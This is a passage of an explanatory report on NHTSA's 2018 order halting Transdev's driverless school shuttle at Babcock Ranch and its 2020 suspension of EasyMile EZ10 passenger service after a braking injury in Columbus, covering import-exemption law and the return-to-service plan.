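# NHTSA's actions against the Transdev and EasyMile automated shuttles, 2018 to 2020

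## What are these shuttles, and why did they need NHTSA's permission?

In October 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, told the transit company Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren in a driverless shuttle at Babcock Ranch, Florida. In February 2020 the agency suspended passenger service in every EasyMile shuttle in the United States after a rider fell during a sudden stop in Columbus, Ohio.

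Both orders concerned the EZ10, a small electric bus that the French company EasyMile designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Because the EZ10 does not meet US safety standards, a company that wanted to run one on American roads needed NHTSA's written permission to import it and had to accept NHTSA's terms.

### The EZ10

The EZ10 is about four meters long, a little under two wide and nearly three high. According to the trade publisher UST Media, Ligier builds the vehicle, and an electronic limiter cuts its top speed from 45 km/h to 25 km/h (about 15 mph). EasyMile's product page, *Evolving solution built to high specifications*, gives a maximum of 12 passengers, while a 2020 Transport Topics news report, *NHTSA Lets Self-Driving Shuttle Resume Carrying People*, gives 12 to 15. Shuttles of this type usually have four to eight seats, and everyone else stands. EasyMile's page says seat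 belts "can be fitted", which suggests they are optional.

The shuttle locates itself using satellite positioning, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), stereo cameras, radar, motion sensors and a running measure of distance traveled. A second set of lidars and radars detects obstacles. The shuttle has no driver's seat, but a safety operator on board monitors it and can take control with a handset. UST Media reports that most EZ10s in service run this way to satisfy local rules.

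The shuttle normally follows a fixed route that engineers have mapped. Cregger, Dawes and colleagues (2018) surveyed this class of vehicle for the US Department of Transportation in *Low-Speed Automated Shuttles*, published a month before the Babcock Ranch order. Five of the ten American pilots they picked out involved the EZ10. They thought the shuttles should still count as prototypes. A shuttle might not be able to tell a pedestrian from a flock of birds or a windblown bag, and the attendant might have to drive it by hand around anything blocking the mapped path. Every deployment they looked at had an attendant on board, and they saw no clear way to do without one.

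The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are the rules a vehicle must meet before anyone may sell it in the United States or import it, unless an exemption applies. They include requirements for controls that a human driver uses. Cregger and colleagues give three examples of design features that put the shuttles outside the standards: no steering wheel, no brake pedal, and an unusual seating arrangement. These features are unrelated to how well the shuttle drives itself. In 2018 there was no federal safety standard for automated driving and no agreed test for it. The EZ10 needed permission because of its hardware, but NHTSA could then ask about everything else, including how the shuttle behaved in traffic.

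### Maker, operator and importer

A shuttle service usually involves a maker, an operator and a sponsor. EasyMile makes the vehicle and supplies its automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within set conditions. The operator staffs and maintains the shuttle from day to day. Transdev is an operator, as are competitors such as First Transit and Keolis, and all of them also run conventional transit. The sponsor is the organization that wants the service, such as a city, a university or a property developer.

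The pilot in Arlington, Texas, is an example of how the work is divided. Two EZ10s ran there from August 2017 to August 2018. The National Academies' *Low-Speed Automated Vehicles (LSAVs) in Public Transportation* describes this as the first regular public service by a low-speed automated shuttle in the country. The city planned and evaluated the pilot, First Transit oversaw daily operations and trained and supervised the attendants, and EasyMile made the vehicles.

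The importer matters most to NHTSA because it holds the import permission and is responsible for meeting its terms. It need not be the manufacturer, since the import rules apply to anyone who offers a vehicle for importation. Transport Topics reported that by 2020 various importers held the permits for individual EasyMile shuttles, so NHTSA had to deal with them as well as with EasyMile.

### How an ordinary vehicle gets on the road

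Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets the basic rule that nobody may manufacture for sale, sell or import a motor vehicle unless it complies with the applicable safety standards and has a certificate of compliance. Under section 30115, the manufacturer, not the government, certifies the vehicle with a permanent label. It may not do so if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material way.

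Manufacturers can sell a new model without NHTSA's advance approval. If a vehicle turns out to violate a standard or have a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer does not act. The burden is on the agency to find the problem and make its case.

The EZ10 could not enter through this system because nobody could honestly put the label on it. Section 30112 bans making, selling and importing such vehicles but not driving them, so the border is the natural place for NHTSA to intervene when a shuttle comes from abroad.

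Congress allowed exceptions to the ban. One, added in December 2015, lets a manufacturer test uncertified vehicles on the road without asking NHTSA, but only if it had already distributed certified vehicles in the United States by that date. Established carmakers qualify, but transit operators and shuttle startups without that record do not. Another is a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations, for which NHTSA must publish the application and take public comments.

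The shuttles entered the country by a third route, section 30114, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*. It allows the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises here, to exempt a vehicle from the ban "on terms the Secretary decides are necessary" for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. It neither requires public comment nor lists permissible terms.

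### The import permission, step by step

Part 591 of NHTSA's regulations sets out the procedure for applying section 30114. The current text, in the eCFR's *Importation of Vehicles and Equipment* (1989), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, is a reliable guide to both shuttle cases, because the relevant wording of the statute and regulations was the same for Transdev in 2018 and EasyMile's importers in 2020 as it was in June 2026. Congress last amended sections 30112 and 30114 in December 2015. NHTSA last amended section 591.7, on restrictions, in August 2011, and section 591.6, on the importer's paperwork, in September 2015. The March 2022 change to section 591.5, which lists the permitted kinds of import, was part of a program for replicas of old cars, as the U.S. Department of Transportation explains in its summary of the rule, and did not concern research or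 demonstrations.

The importer first needs a permitted purpose. Section 591.5(j) allows a non-compliant vehicle to enter "solely for the purpose of" research, investigations, show or display, demonstrations or training, or competitive racing. Congress included the word "solely" in the exemption it passed in 1988. The drafters who reorganized the statute in 1994 dropped the word as unnecessary, but it remains in the regulation. Passenger transport is not among the purposes, so a city that wanted a shuttle to carry passengers had to present the service as research or as a demonstration. Part 591 does not define either term, which leaves open how regular and useful a service can become before it stops being a demonstration.

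An original manufacturer of certified vehicles can import a test vehicle for these purposes without a permission letter, but everyone else must apply for one in advance. Most imports of this kind enter without a letter. NHTSA's *Reports, Forms and Record Keeping Requirements* (2018), a notice about import paperwork, counts 7,319 entries in 2015, and importers had requested letters for only 336 of them.

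Section 591.6(f)(1) requires the importer's request to identify the vehicle and state the specific purpose of the import, including "a description of the use to be made of the vehicle". If driving on public roads is an integral part of that purpose, the importer must also ask for permission to do so, explain why it is necessary and estimate how long it will last. The request must also state what will happen to the vehicle at the end, and when. The description of use matters because NHTSA considers it when deciding what to allow.

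For automated vehicles NHTSA wanted to know more. It had begun to receive applications for them in late 2016, some from importers who hoped to take members of the public for rides. In the same notice, which came out in March 2018, NHTSA listed the extra questions it would ask:

- how far the vehicle meets the FMVSS or other safety standards, and how fast it can go
- how much testing it has had in autonomous mode, and whether it has crashed or hurt anyone
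- whether it is a prototype or a production model
- whether a trained operator will be on board and can take control immediately
- whether members of the public will have access to it while it drives itself

NHTSA expected about 25 such applications a year and thought each could take up to ten hours to review, compared with less than one hour for a vehicle without an automated driving system. Ten hours is not much time to judge whether a new kind of vehicle is safe to carry the public, so the agency was relying heavily on what applicants told it and on the conditions it could impose.

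If NHTSA agrees, it issues a permission letter. The importer attaches a copy to the customs declaration, form HS-7, and ticks Box 7, according to NHTSA's *Temporary Importations*. The letter can carry conditions, and those NHTSA described in 2018 included an annual report on every vehicle, a label warning riders that the vehicle does not meet all the safety standards, and notice to the agency of any crash or other incident. NHTSA used "incident" broadly, to include near misses and situations that the automated driving system could not handle without modification. Even so, it predicted only five incident reports a year from some 75 importers, which looks low for vehicles that Cregger and colleagues described at the time as prototypes that needed frequent intervention.

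Section 591.7, *Restrictions on importations* in the eCFR, limits what the importer may do after the shuttle arrives. Under paragraph (c), an importer that needed a permission letter may not sell the vehicle, transfer it, license it or drive it on public roads, except on terms that NHTSA has authorized in writing. The letter must therefore also cover any transfer to a city or contractor. Depending on how the importer handles customs duty, the shuttle may stay in the country for three years, or up to five with NHTSA's approval. Staying beyond five years requires further written permission.

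Under paragraph (d), an importer that breaks a term of a letter allowing road use is treated as violating section 30112(a), the basic ban on non-compliant vehicles, and NHTSA may seek a civil penalty. The breach also voids the authorization, and the vehicle must leave the country.

Paragraph (d) also gives importers of show or display vehicles, typically collectors' rare cars, a protection that it does not give importers of research or demonstration vehicles. If NHTSA tentatively concludes that a show or display importer has broken a term, it must give the importer or owner a chance to present "data, views, and arguments" before making that conclusion final. The regulation gives no reason for the difference, but it may be that a collector expects to keep the car permanently, while a research vehicle is in the country only temporarily. NHTSA can still hear a shuttle importer's side first,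 and other law may sometimes require it to, but Part 591 does not entitle the importer to a hearing before the shuttle stops.

Paragraph (d) applies only when an importer breaks the terms of its permission, and the consequences are a penalty, loss of the permission and export of the shuttle. It does not provide for suspending a permission or for stopping one use of a shuttle while another continues, and it does not cover a shuttle that injures someone while its importer is keeping to every term. For a milder or quicker response, NHTSA has to rely on the terms themselves. Section 30114 gives it wide freedom to set them, and paragraph (c) forbids road use outside them, so an importer whose letter allows NHTSA to halt operations has little ground to object when NHTSA does so.

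## Why did NHTSA stop the school shuttle at Babcock Ranch?

NHTSA stopped the shuttle because Transdev was using it to take children to school. The agency said Transdev had not disclosed that use or obtained approval for it. The dispute was over what Transdev's import permission allowed. Nobody reported an injury, and NHTSA did not claim that the shuttle had malfunctioned.

### The school pilot

Babcock Ranch is a planned, solar-powered town near Fort Myers, built by the developer Kitson & Partners. Just over 60 families had moved in by October 2018, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Orders Autonomous School Shuttle to Stop Operating*. Transdev was already running an EZ10 there on weekends. NHTSA said in its news release on the case that it had given Transdev permission in March 2018 to import the shuttle temporarily for testing and demonstration.

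Transdev planned to use a yellow 12-person EZ10 to take students to Babcock Neighborhood School, a public charter school, starting in fall 2018. *Transdev, Babcock Ranch Debut First Autonomous School Shuttle* (Parsons, 2018) announced the plan on the developer's website on August 31. Transdev was completing more than two months of tests on the school routes and hoped families would eventually book door-to-door rides through an app.

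The service began on Friday, September 21. The shuttle picked students up at a dedicated stop, and parents could ride along. In *Transdev Launches AV School Shuttle Pilot at Babcock Ranch*, Transdev communications manager Scott Hagen wrote that the company would run the shuttle on more days if the pilot succeeded. Transdev wanted to learn how often students would use the shuttle and whether they would take it in bad weather, according to Automotive Fleet's *Pupil Transportation Experts Remain Open, Cautious as Autonomous Projects Advance*.

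The school shuttle was a very small operation. Transdev (2018) said in a statement after the order that the shuttle had run only on Fridays, for five weeks. It carried at most five students, the same ones each time, three blocks each morning and afternoon. It went no faster than 8 mph, always had a safety monitor on board, and stayed on private roads. The families had given specific approval. On other school days the children walked or biked.

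### The letter and its date

News reports give different dates for NHTSA's order. School Transportation News dated the letter Wednesday, October 17, and Schlosser (2018), in *NHTSA Directs Operator of Driverless Shuttle to Stop Transporting Children*, also put the order on Wednesday. Jalopnik's *Feds Order Company to Stop Shuttling Florida Kids to School* dated the letter Friday, October 19. Insurance Journal, which carried the Reuters report, also put the order "late on Friday" and its announcement on Monday.

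The Friday date probably belongs to the news release. Metroforensics (2018) reposted a copy dated October 19, and Reason's *Regulatory Hysteria About Children, Driverless Cars Combines to Shut Down Autonomous School* reported that the agency announced on Friday that it had sent a letter. So NHTSA most likely wrote the letter on Wednesday and published the release on Friday, and the national press covered the story on Monday.

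The date the service ended is less clear. On Monday, October 22, Transdev said that it had discussed the pilot with NHTSA the week before and had stopped it one week early, though the letter had not yet arrived. It later told Smart Cities Dive (2018) that it had stopped before NHTSA issued a statement. But if the shuttle ran on five consecutive Fridays starting September 21, it made its last school trips on October 19, two days after the date on the letter, and the company canceled only the sixth Friday. Transdev could still have decided to stop before NHTSA's release came out late that day.

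NHTSA said Transdev had asked to use the shuttle for a specific demonstration project, "not as a school bus". The agency said school buses have their own safety standards because they carry children, whom it called "a vulnerable population". Heidi King, NHTSA's deputy administrator, called the use of a non-compliant test vehicle as a school bus "irresponsible, inappropriate, and in direct violation" of the project's terms. The full letter does not appear to be public, so this account relies on NHTSA's release and the passages quoted in the trade press.

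In the letter, as Schlosser quoted it, NHTSA told Transdev that with fuller information it would have looked at whether the shuttle met the bus and school bus rules and "whether additional conditions were necessary to ensure the safety of children." NHTSA's complaint was that it never had the chance to decide. It did not quite say it would have refused, and it may have been willing to approve some version of the service.

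NHTSA threatened Transdev with a civil penalty, the voiding of the import permission, and export of the vehicle if it failed to act. Part 591 sets these consequences for breaking a term of the permission. Taken literally, the regulation voids the permission after a violation even if the importer then complies, but NHTSA gave Transdev a chance to comply and did not order an end to the weekend service.

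### Was the shuttle a school bus?

Congress defined a school bus in section 30125 of Title 49. The definition in the U.S. Code (2009) has two parts. The passenger vehicle must be "designed to carry a driver and more than 10 passengers", and the Secretary of Transportation must find that significant use for trips to or from school or school events is likely. The law lists eight areas for safety standards:

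- emergency exits
- interior protection for occupants
- floor strength
- seating systems
- crashworthiness of the body and frame, including in a rollover
- vehicle operating systems
- windows and windshields
- fuel systems

The resulting equipment includes flashing lights and a stop arm, which warn other drivers. NHTSA's *School Bus Regulations FAQs* explains that large school buses also have strong, closely spaced seats with energy-absorbing backs, which protect children in a crash even if they are not wearing belts. A child who is standing gets none of that protection. Some passengers have to stand when an EZ10 is full, although five students might all have found seats.

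NHTSA has long measured a vehicle's capacity by its seats, so the 12-person capacity Transdev advertised did not by itself make the shuttle a bus. In *FMVSR Interpretation*, Berndt (1979) replied for NHTSA about vehicles that were labeled for 15 people but had only eight or nine seats. He wrote that a vehicle with eight designated seating positions is not a bus and need not meet the school bus standards. Miller (1985), then NHTSA's chief counsel, gave the same test in *FMVSS Interpretation*, defining buses as vehicles with more than ten seating and wheelchair positions. The federal truck and bus safety agency, FMCSA, also excludes standing room under a separate rule, *§383.5* (2020), where "designed to transport" covers only designated seats, even in a vehicle built for standing passengers.

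An EZ10 with the four to eight seats that Cregger and colleagues gave as typical has too few seats to be a bus, but wheelchair space could change that. Under the definitions reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *571.3 Definitions*, a place for securing a wheelchair counts as four seats when the vehicle is for school transport. A shuttle with eight seats and one such place would count as having 12 seats and be a bus, while one with six seats and one such place would count as having ten and would not. Neither NHTSA's release nor Transdev's statement describes the layout of the Babcock Ranch shuttle, so it remains uncertain whether it was a bus.

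The other half of the definition is significant use for school transport. In a 1988 letter to a lawyer for the state of North Carolina, NHTSA explained that it decides this case by case and had read the words broadly, so that a bus carrying students must meet the standards even if that is not its main purpose. The shuttle carried only five children, on Fridays, but the service existed to take them to school, and Transdev meant to expand it.

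Transdev's Hagen, citing Florida's requirements, told School Bus Fleet in an interview reposted by Automotive Fleet, "We're very careful about not calling it a school bus." He argued that the requirements did not apply because neither the school nor its district was involved. Florida's education department agreed that a private service on private property was outside its jurisdiction. These points matter little under federal law because, according to NHTSA, what counts is how a vehicle is likely to be used, not who buys it. The developer's spokeswoman also told School Transportation News that anyone could ride, but photographs showed a yellow shuttle with "school" on the front.

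If anyone could ride the shuttle, Transdev might have argued that it fell under an exception to NHTSA's definition of a school bus. The definition excludes a bus "designed and sold for operation as a common carrier in urban ..." (Federal Register, 2010). But when a school bus contractor claimed that its state carrier's certificate exempted it from the federal rules, NHTSA replied that buses bought by such carriers are not automatically exempt.

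NHTSA did not need to win any of these arguments to stop the shuttle. Federal school bus law governs how new vehicles are made and sold, and leaves their use to the states. In the same 1988 letter, NHTSA told North Carolina that federal law did not stop a school district from carrying students in a van that failed the school bus standards, although the seller might have broken the law. So even if the EZ10 was a school bus, that alone would not have let NHTSA forbid the Friday trips.

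NHTSA could stop the school shuttle because of the limits on its import permission. The eCFR's *Part 591* required Transdev to describe the intended use in its request, so NHTSA had only to show that the school trips fell outside what it had approved. Because of the school bus standards, NHTSA considered it serious that the request had left out the school trips.

### Transdev's replies

Transdev said it believed that NHTSA had already approved the project "for ridership by adults and children using the same route." NHTSA did not dispute in its release that children could ride on weekends. Reason objected that the government considered a child safe in the shuttle on Saturday but in danger on the way to school. This is a good objection about physical risk, because the vehicle, the slow speed and the attendant were the same.

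The argument is weaker as a reading of what the permission allowed. A use involves more than a route and a type of passenger. A regular trip to school is also further from a demonstration than a weekend ride, because families may come to depend on it. Transdev's conduct suggests that it saw a difference. In August it had presented the school routes as a supplement to its existing service and tested them separately, which fits poorly with the claim that the route was the same. It also asked parents for specific approval, even though children already rode on weekends.

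Transdev announced the school service in August as the first in the world, so it was probably not trying to hide it. Jalopnik asked why NHTSA had taken nearly two months to object. But the announcement was not a request to NHTSA, which Transdev could have made during the couple of months of tests on the school routes.

Transdev claimed that the same shuttle had carried parents and children since November 2017, but NHTSA dated its permission to March 2018. The August announcement dated the start of service to January 2018, when the town opened, which is also before the permission. Transdev may have held an earlier permission. Hagen told School Bus Fleet that the company had operated the shuttle since 2016 and shown it in several places. Transdev may also have started service at Babcock Ranch with a different EZ10. Neither Transdev nor NHTSA explained the conflicting dates, and NHTSA did not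 accuse Transdev of running the shuttle without permission before March.

The private roads give Transdev its best legal argument. Part 591's limits on driving cover use "on the public roads", and its penalties are tied to letters that authorize "on-road use", according to the eCFR's *§ 591.7 Restrictions on importations*. If the streets were not public roads, Transdev could argue that it had needed no permission to drive there. The definitions in Part 591 do not settle whether a privately owned street in an inhabited town is a public road. The shuttle also shared these streets with other vehicles. In WINK News' *NHTSA deems driverless shuttle ‘irresponsible and inappropriate’* (2018), one resident said that "a lot of traffic" and big trucks had made the first few rides nerve-racking.

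The argument would probably be insufficient even if the streets were private, because the limit on permitted purposes applies wherever the importer drives the vehicle. If the March letter did authorize road use, the penalties cover "any violation" of its terms, with no exception for private property. The outcome would depend on the letter's exact wording, which neither NHTSA's release nor Transdev's statement quotes.

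Parental consent makes no legal difference, because NHTSA sets the terms under Part 591 and no passenger or parent can waive them. Consent does partly counter the moral charge that Transdev acted irresponsibly, but how much depends on what the parents knew. Transdev did not say whether it had told them that the shuttle lacked the protections of a school bus.

In its last reply, Transdev said it had stopped voluntarily, "out of deference to NHTSA". This may have been true in that it agreed to stop before the letter reached it, but it had already talked to NHTSA, which could have had the shuttle sent out of the country. NHTSA instead said that Transdev "will stop unapproved operations." Stopping would not undo any violation that had already happened, but it gave NHTSA less reason to pursue one.

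The press reports from that October record a threatened penalty but no fine. Syd Kitson, the developer's chief executive, told WINK News that the order was a surprise and disputed that the project had broken its terms. His company still hoped to reach an agreement with NHTSA and restart the school route.

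## Why did one passenger's fall in Columbus halt EasyMile service in ten states?

NHTSA stopped passenger service in every EasyMile shuttle in the country because one had braked hard for no known reason, and others of the same kind might do the same. Unlike the dispute at Babcock Ranch, which was about what the shuttle was used for, the one in Columbus was about whether people could ride in it safely.

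### The Linden LEAP

The Linden LEAP was a free shuttle service in Linden, a residential Columbus neighborhood. Smart Columbus (2020), a smart-city initiative that the city helps lead, announced the launch on February 5. Two EZ10s ran a 2.9-mile route with four stops, with a shuttle reaching each stop about every 12 minutes. The route connected a bus rapid transit line with a recreation center, a community house and other local services. WOSU's *Federal Regulators Suspend Driverless Shuttles Across Country After Columbus Incident* reports that it was considered the first daily driverless route in a residential area in the country.

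The EZ10s had arrived in December 2019. Knight reports in *NHTSA OKs EasyMile's Resumption of U.S. Passenger Operations* that the team first ran them in a parking lot under a limited testing permit and moved to the real route once it had the full exemption. A local transit company, EmpowerBus, supplied the safety operators.

The launch release gives the shuttle's top speed as 25 mph, but Smart Columbus (2019) had earlier announced the EZ10's usual electronic limit of 15 mph, so the higher figure may be a mistake for 25 km/h. The shuttle was going much slower than either speed when the passenger fell.

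On February 20, one of the shuttles pulled away from the stop at the Douglas Community Recreation Center with two passengers and a safety operator on board. It had reached 7.1 mph when it braked suddenly. *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020) describes the onboard video, in which the three people were chatting about how the shuttle worked when the stop threw the operator off his feet and one passenger out of her seat. The operator restarted the shuttle to get it out of the road, and a passenger swore at him and asked why they were moving. Medics took the 44-year-old woman who had fallen to the hospital with minor injuries.

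Smart Columbus later wrote that the passenger "slipped" from her seat, but that word understates the force of the stop, which also knocked down a trained attendant.

### From a local pause to a national order

Smart Columbus suspended both Linden shuttles after the fall. The fullest account is in Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles*, which is dated 2024 but was evidently written in 2020, since it describes the return of passengers as a future event. EasyMile's staff arrived on February 24 to begin their review. NHTSA issued its order the next day, five days after the fall.

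Duncan quotes a letter in which NHTSA told operators of the same kind of shuttle that continuing to carry passengers "may present an unacceptable safety risk." Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency's stated purpose was to examine "safety issues related to both vehicle technology and operations." So NHTSA was interested in the attendants and their procedures as well as the brakes.

The order applied only to passengers, so EasyMile could keep testing its shuttles on the road in all ten states. It made sense to remove passengers first because a shuttle that brakes hard is most dangerous to the people inside. EasyMile called the continued testing "a clear indication" that NHTSA considered the shuttles safe for other road users, but letting tests continue with an attendant on board is not a finding that the vehicle is safe. An unexpected stop also puts the driver behind at risk, and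 Columbus was already telling motorists to keep their distance for that reason, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020).

NHTSA acted before anyone knew the cause of the fall. It did not have to prove a defect first, as it would have to do to force a recall of an ordinary bus. The news reports mention no breach of an import permission, so NHTSA was probably relying on conditions in the permission letters rather than on the penalties in Part 591.

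Jason Levine, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said the halt might have been right but that it "smacks of a PR stunt" because it came on the day of a federal hearing that faulted NHTSA's oversight of Tesla. Utah had to stop its own EasyMile shuttle, but the state's transportation department supported the decision.

### Sixteen shuttles or sixteen cities?

Duncan, Shepardson and WOSU report that the order covered 16 shuttles in ten states. The Associated Press reported 16 cities but listed 17: four in Utah, three each in Texas and Virginia, and one each in Ohio, New Jersey, Florida, Colorado, California, Delaware and North Carolina.

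These places are in ten states, but they do not match the shuttles one for one. The Utah Department of Transportation had a single EZ10, which it moved around the state, so the four Utah cities account for one vehicle. According to FOX 13's *Federal agency brings driverless car pilot program in Utah to stop*, that shuttle had most recently been in St. George, which is not on the list. Duncan counts two shuttles in Virginia, where the list has three cities, and Columbus had two. That makes five shuttles in those three states and leaves 11 for the other nine cities, which is possible if a couple of them had more than one.

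The Associated Press therefore appears to have listed places where the shuttles had run or had permission to run. Smart Cities Dive reported ten cities but probably meant ten states. The best count is 16 shuttles in ten states, not all of which were carrying passengers. Neither Virginia project was carrying passengers, and officials there expected no disruption.

### Why the shuttle braked

Knight reports that EasyMile's staff pulled the shuttle's logs and reviewed video from inside and outside the vehicle. They found no obstacle to blame. The shuttle's steering had deviated slightly, which Smart Columbus compares to a steering wheel slipping in a car.

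EasyMile programs the EZ10 with a safety chain, a set of conditions that must all hold for the shuttle to keep moving. One of them evidently limits how far the steering can deviate, and the shuttle braked when the deviation exceeded that limit. Smart Columbus adds that how weight is distributed on board and the state of the road can also affect whether the shuttle meets its conditions. Neither Smart Columbus nor EasyMile gives the size of the deviation, the limit or how hard the shuttle braked.

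The safety chain worked as EasyMile had designed it, and that design caused a passenger's injury. A rough calculation shows how such an injury can happen at jogging speed.

A speed of 7.1 mph is about 3.2 meters per second. Suppose the shuttle braked at 5 m/s², roughly half the acceleration of gravity. This rate is only illustrative. The stopping time is the speed divided by the braking rate, and the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the rate:

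- time: 3.2 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.6 seconds
- distance: 3.2² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 1 meter

The shuttle stops in one meter, so a pedestrian two meters ahead would be unharmed. But only friction with the seat and floor slows a rider without a belt. If it slows her at 3 m/s², also an assumed figure, she needs about 1.7 meters to stop. She therefore slides 0.7 meters forward relative to the seat, which is enough to put her on the floor. A standing rider is worse off because his feet stop with the floor while the rest of his body keeps moving.

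Braking at 2 m/s² would have kept the passenger in her seat, but the shuttle would then have needed about 2.5 meters to stop and would have hit the pedestrian.

EasyMile's *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension* defends the Columbus stop as "the safest response". Before the cause was known, Sharad Agarwal, the company's senior vice president, had told the Associated Press, "We'd be more concerned if it didn't stop." This defense is strong when something is in the way, but weaker for a slight steering deviation with nobody ahead, where an extra meter and a half of stopping distance might have done no harm. EasyMile could answer that a steering fault may be the start of something worse, and that a shuttle that cannot tell a small slip from a failure should stop at once. Still, the company later modified the command that had caused the stop, "for improved performance",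 so it too seems to have thought that the shuttle could have responded better.

EasyMile also argued that passengers sometimes fall on subways and trams, which it said brake more abruptly. It gave no braking figures for either, so the comparison is hard to assess.

### The earlier injury in Utah

A very similar fall had happened seven months earlier, in July 2019, after two employees of the Utah State Tax Commission boarded the state's EZ10 at an office complex in Salt Lake City. The shuttle was going about 12 mph on a straight stretch when it made an emergency stop. *Autonomous shuttle passenger injured following sudden stop* (ITS International, 2019) quotes a commission spokesman as saying that "it wasn't a slow-down stop." One of the employees, a 76-year-old man, fell off his seat and hit his face on a grab bar, Deseret News reported.

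The same spokesman told Deseret News that the man's facial injuries were serious, but the state transportation department later called them minor. The man went to the hospital and was back at work the next day.

The trigger was different from the one in Columbus. Tests found no failure in the shuttle, and its data showed that the sensors had responded to an obstacle ahead. The attendant had seen nothing in the way, and nobody identified the obstacle. Smart Columbus says insects and exhaust fumes can set off the sensors, so the obstacle may have been something a person wouldn't notice.

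Utah took the shuttle out of service for 24 hours. The Register's *Literally braking news* reported that the state then cut the top speed from 12 mph to 9 mph, told attendants to warn riders about sudden stops and put a sign on the back for other drivers. EasyMile said it had also added signs for riders. John Gleason, the transportation department's spokesman, told The Register he was "very confident that this is not an accident that will repeat itself."

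The Columbus passenger fell at 7.1 mph, below Utah's reduced limit. Lowering the speed shortens a hard stop but does not make it gentler. With the same illustrative braking and friction as before, a rider at 9 mph would still slide about 1.1 meters. Warnings did not prevent the second injury either. After the fall, a city spokeswoman told Smart Cities Dive that signs and operators in the Linden shuttles reminded passengers to hold on.

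NHTSA does not appear to have acted on the Utah injury. Deseret News and The Register describe only what the state and EasyMile did, and The Salt Lake Tribune's February 2020 article, *Feds halt autonomous shuttle testing in Utah, 9 other states*, mentions only a local inspection. NHTSA may have known about the injury, since under its 2018 notice permission letters could require importers to report incidents. NHTSA did not explain why it treated the two cases differently. One likely reason is that the Utah injury had an explanation of sorts, an obstacle, while the Columbus fall at first had none. Another is that a second rider had fallen in the same way, which made the problem look less like bad luck.

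Both of the emergency stops described here injured someone, at speeds at which passengers might not think to brace themselves. Two injuries are very few among the tens of thousands of passengers EasyMile said its American projects had carried. The Utah Department of Transportation counted 6,878 riders and one notable injury over its whole pilot. Of the 822 riders who answered its survey, 98% felt safe on board, but most riders never experienced an emergency stop.

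### The return plan

NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan for returning to service in mid-May 2020. EasyMile had drawn it up with advice from Smart Columbus and ten other American organizations that used its shuttles. Transport Topics reported that NHTSA found six corrective actions sufficient to reduce the risk of a sudden stop. The published lists of these actions do not agree:

| Measure | Transport Topics | Smart Columbus | EasyMile |
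| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software change | Yes | Yes, but not among its six | Yes |
| Seat belts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No standing | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Signs and audio warnings | Warnings, type not given | Yes | Yes |
| More operator training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of operators' performance | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Alternative manual remote for the operator | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

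Smart Columbus lists six changes, counting signs and audio alerts separately. It describes the software change elsewhere, as something EasyMile did after its own investigation. NHTSA may have grouped the measures differently, or the city may have left out the ban on standing.

The software change was the only measure aimed at the cause of the Columbus stop. Smart Columbus's spokeswoman told Knight that EasyMile was loosening the rules in the safety chain, but that they would "still fall within safety parameters." The shuttle would thus allow a somewhat larger deviation before braking. This should mean fewer needless stops, but also a slower reaction when a small deviation is the first sign of a real fault. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the new limit, and neither the company nor the city gave a figure.

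Most of the other measures are meant to protect passengers when the shuttle does brake hard. Seat belts matter most, because Utah and Columbus had already used warnings. But belts protect only riders who wear them, and EasyMile said NHTSA was letting local operators decide how to manage their use. The Verge's *Self-driving shuttle company adds seatbelts in order to resume US operations* concluded that the belts would not necessarily be mandatory. A ban on standing is easier for an attendant to enforce, but it would reduce the number of people each shuttle could carry.

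Smart Columbus also convened an independent panel, and some of the changes it made on the panel's advice seem to respond to what the onboard video showed. After an incident, operators would limit moving the shuttle unless a supervisor or the police told them to move it. If they had to move it, they would drive it manually and tell passengers what would happen next.

NHTSA's approval alone did not put any shuttle back into service. The agency would also review the plans of the importers that held the permits, and The Verge reported that it had to clear each shuttle after receiving a request showing that all corrective actions were complete. The Verge said local operators such as Smart Columbus would send the request, but Smart Columbus expected EasyMile to do it.

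Smart Columbus (2020) said on May 15 that the adjustments would "reduce – but not entirely prevent – sudden stops", and in its longer account it warned passengers that the vehicle might stop unexpectedly.

### What became of the shuttles

By then the pandemic had become the larger obstacle, because passengers in an EZ10 sit close together. Columbus also needed a new operator because EmpowerBus had gone out of business. In May the city was tentatively planning to resume service in September.

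USDOT's *Provide Careful Landscaping Maintenance along Automated Shuttle Routes* (2022), a summary of lessons from the project, records that the Columbus shuttles carried about 50 passengers in two weeks of service in February 2020. From July 2020 to April 2021, they carried food instead of passengers, taking about 100 boxes a week from the St. Stephen's community house to Rosewind, a large public housing development. USDOT attributes the change to the pandemic and does not mention the suspension.

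The switch to food deliveries also meant that the Linden project barely tested the new passenger protections. The deliveries could not show whether riders would have worn the seat belts or how well the protections would have prevented injuries in a hard stop. The project did gain more experience with the shuttles' sensors. In cold weather, exhaust from gasoline vehicles made the shuttles stop suddenly, and in spring, new growth along the road changed how they behaved.

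## How far does NHTSA's power over unconventional vehicles reach?

NHTSA could stop the shuttles within days because they needed its permission to be on the road. A self-driving car that meets the safety standards doesn't need that permission, so if it drives badly, NHTSA generally has to show that the car has a safety defect and seek a recall. Since 2025 NHTSA has extended its permission system to American-built vehicles and to a commercial robotaxi. It is also rewriting the standards so that fewer vehicles will need permission.

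### If the shuttle had met the standards

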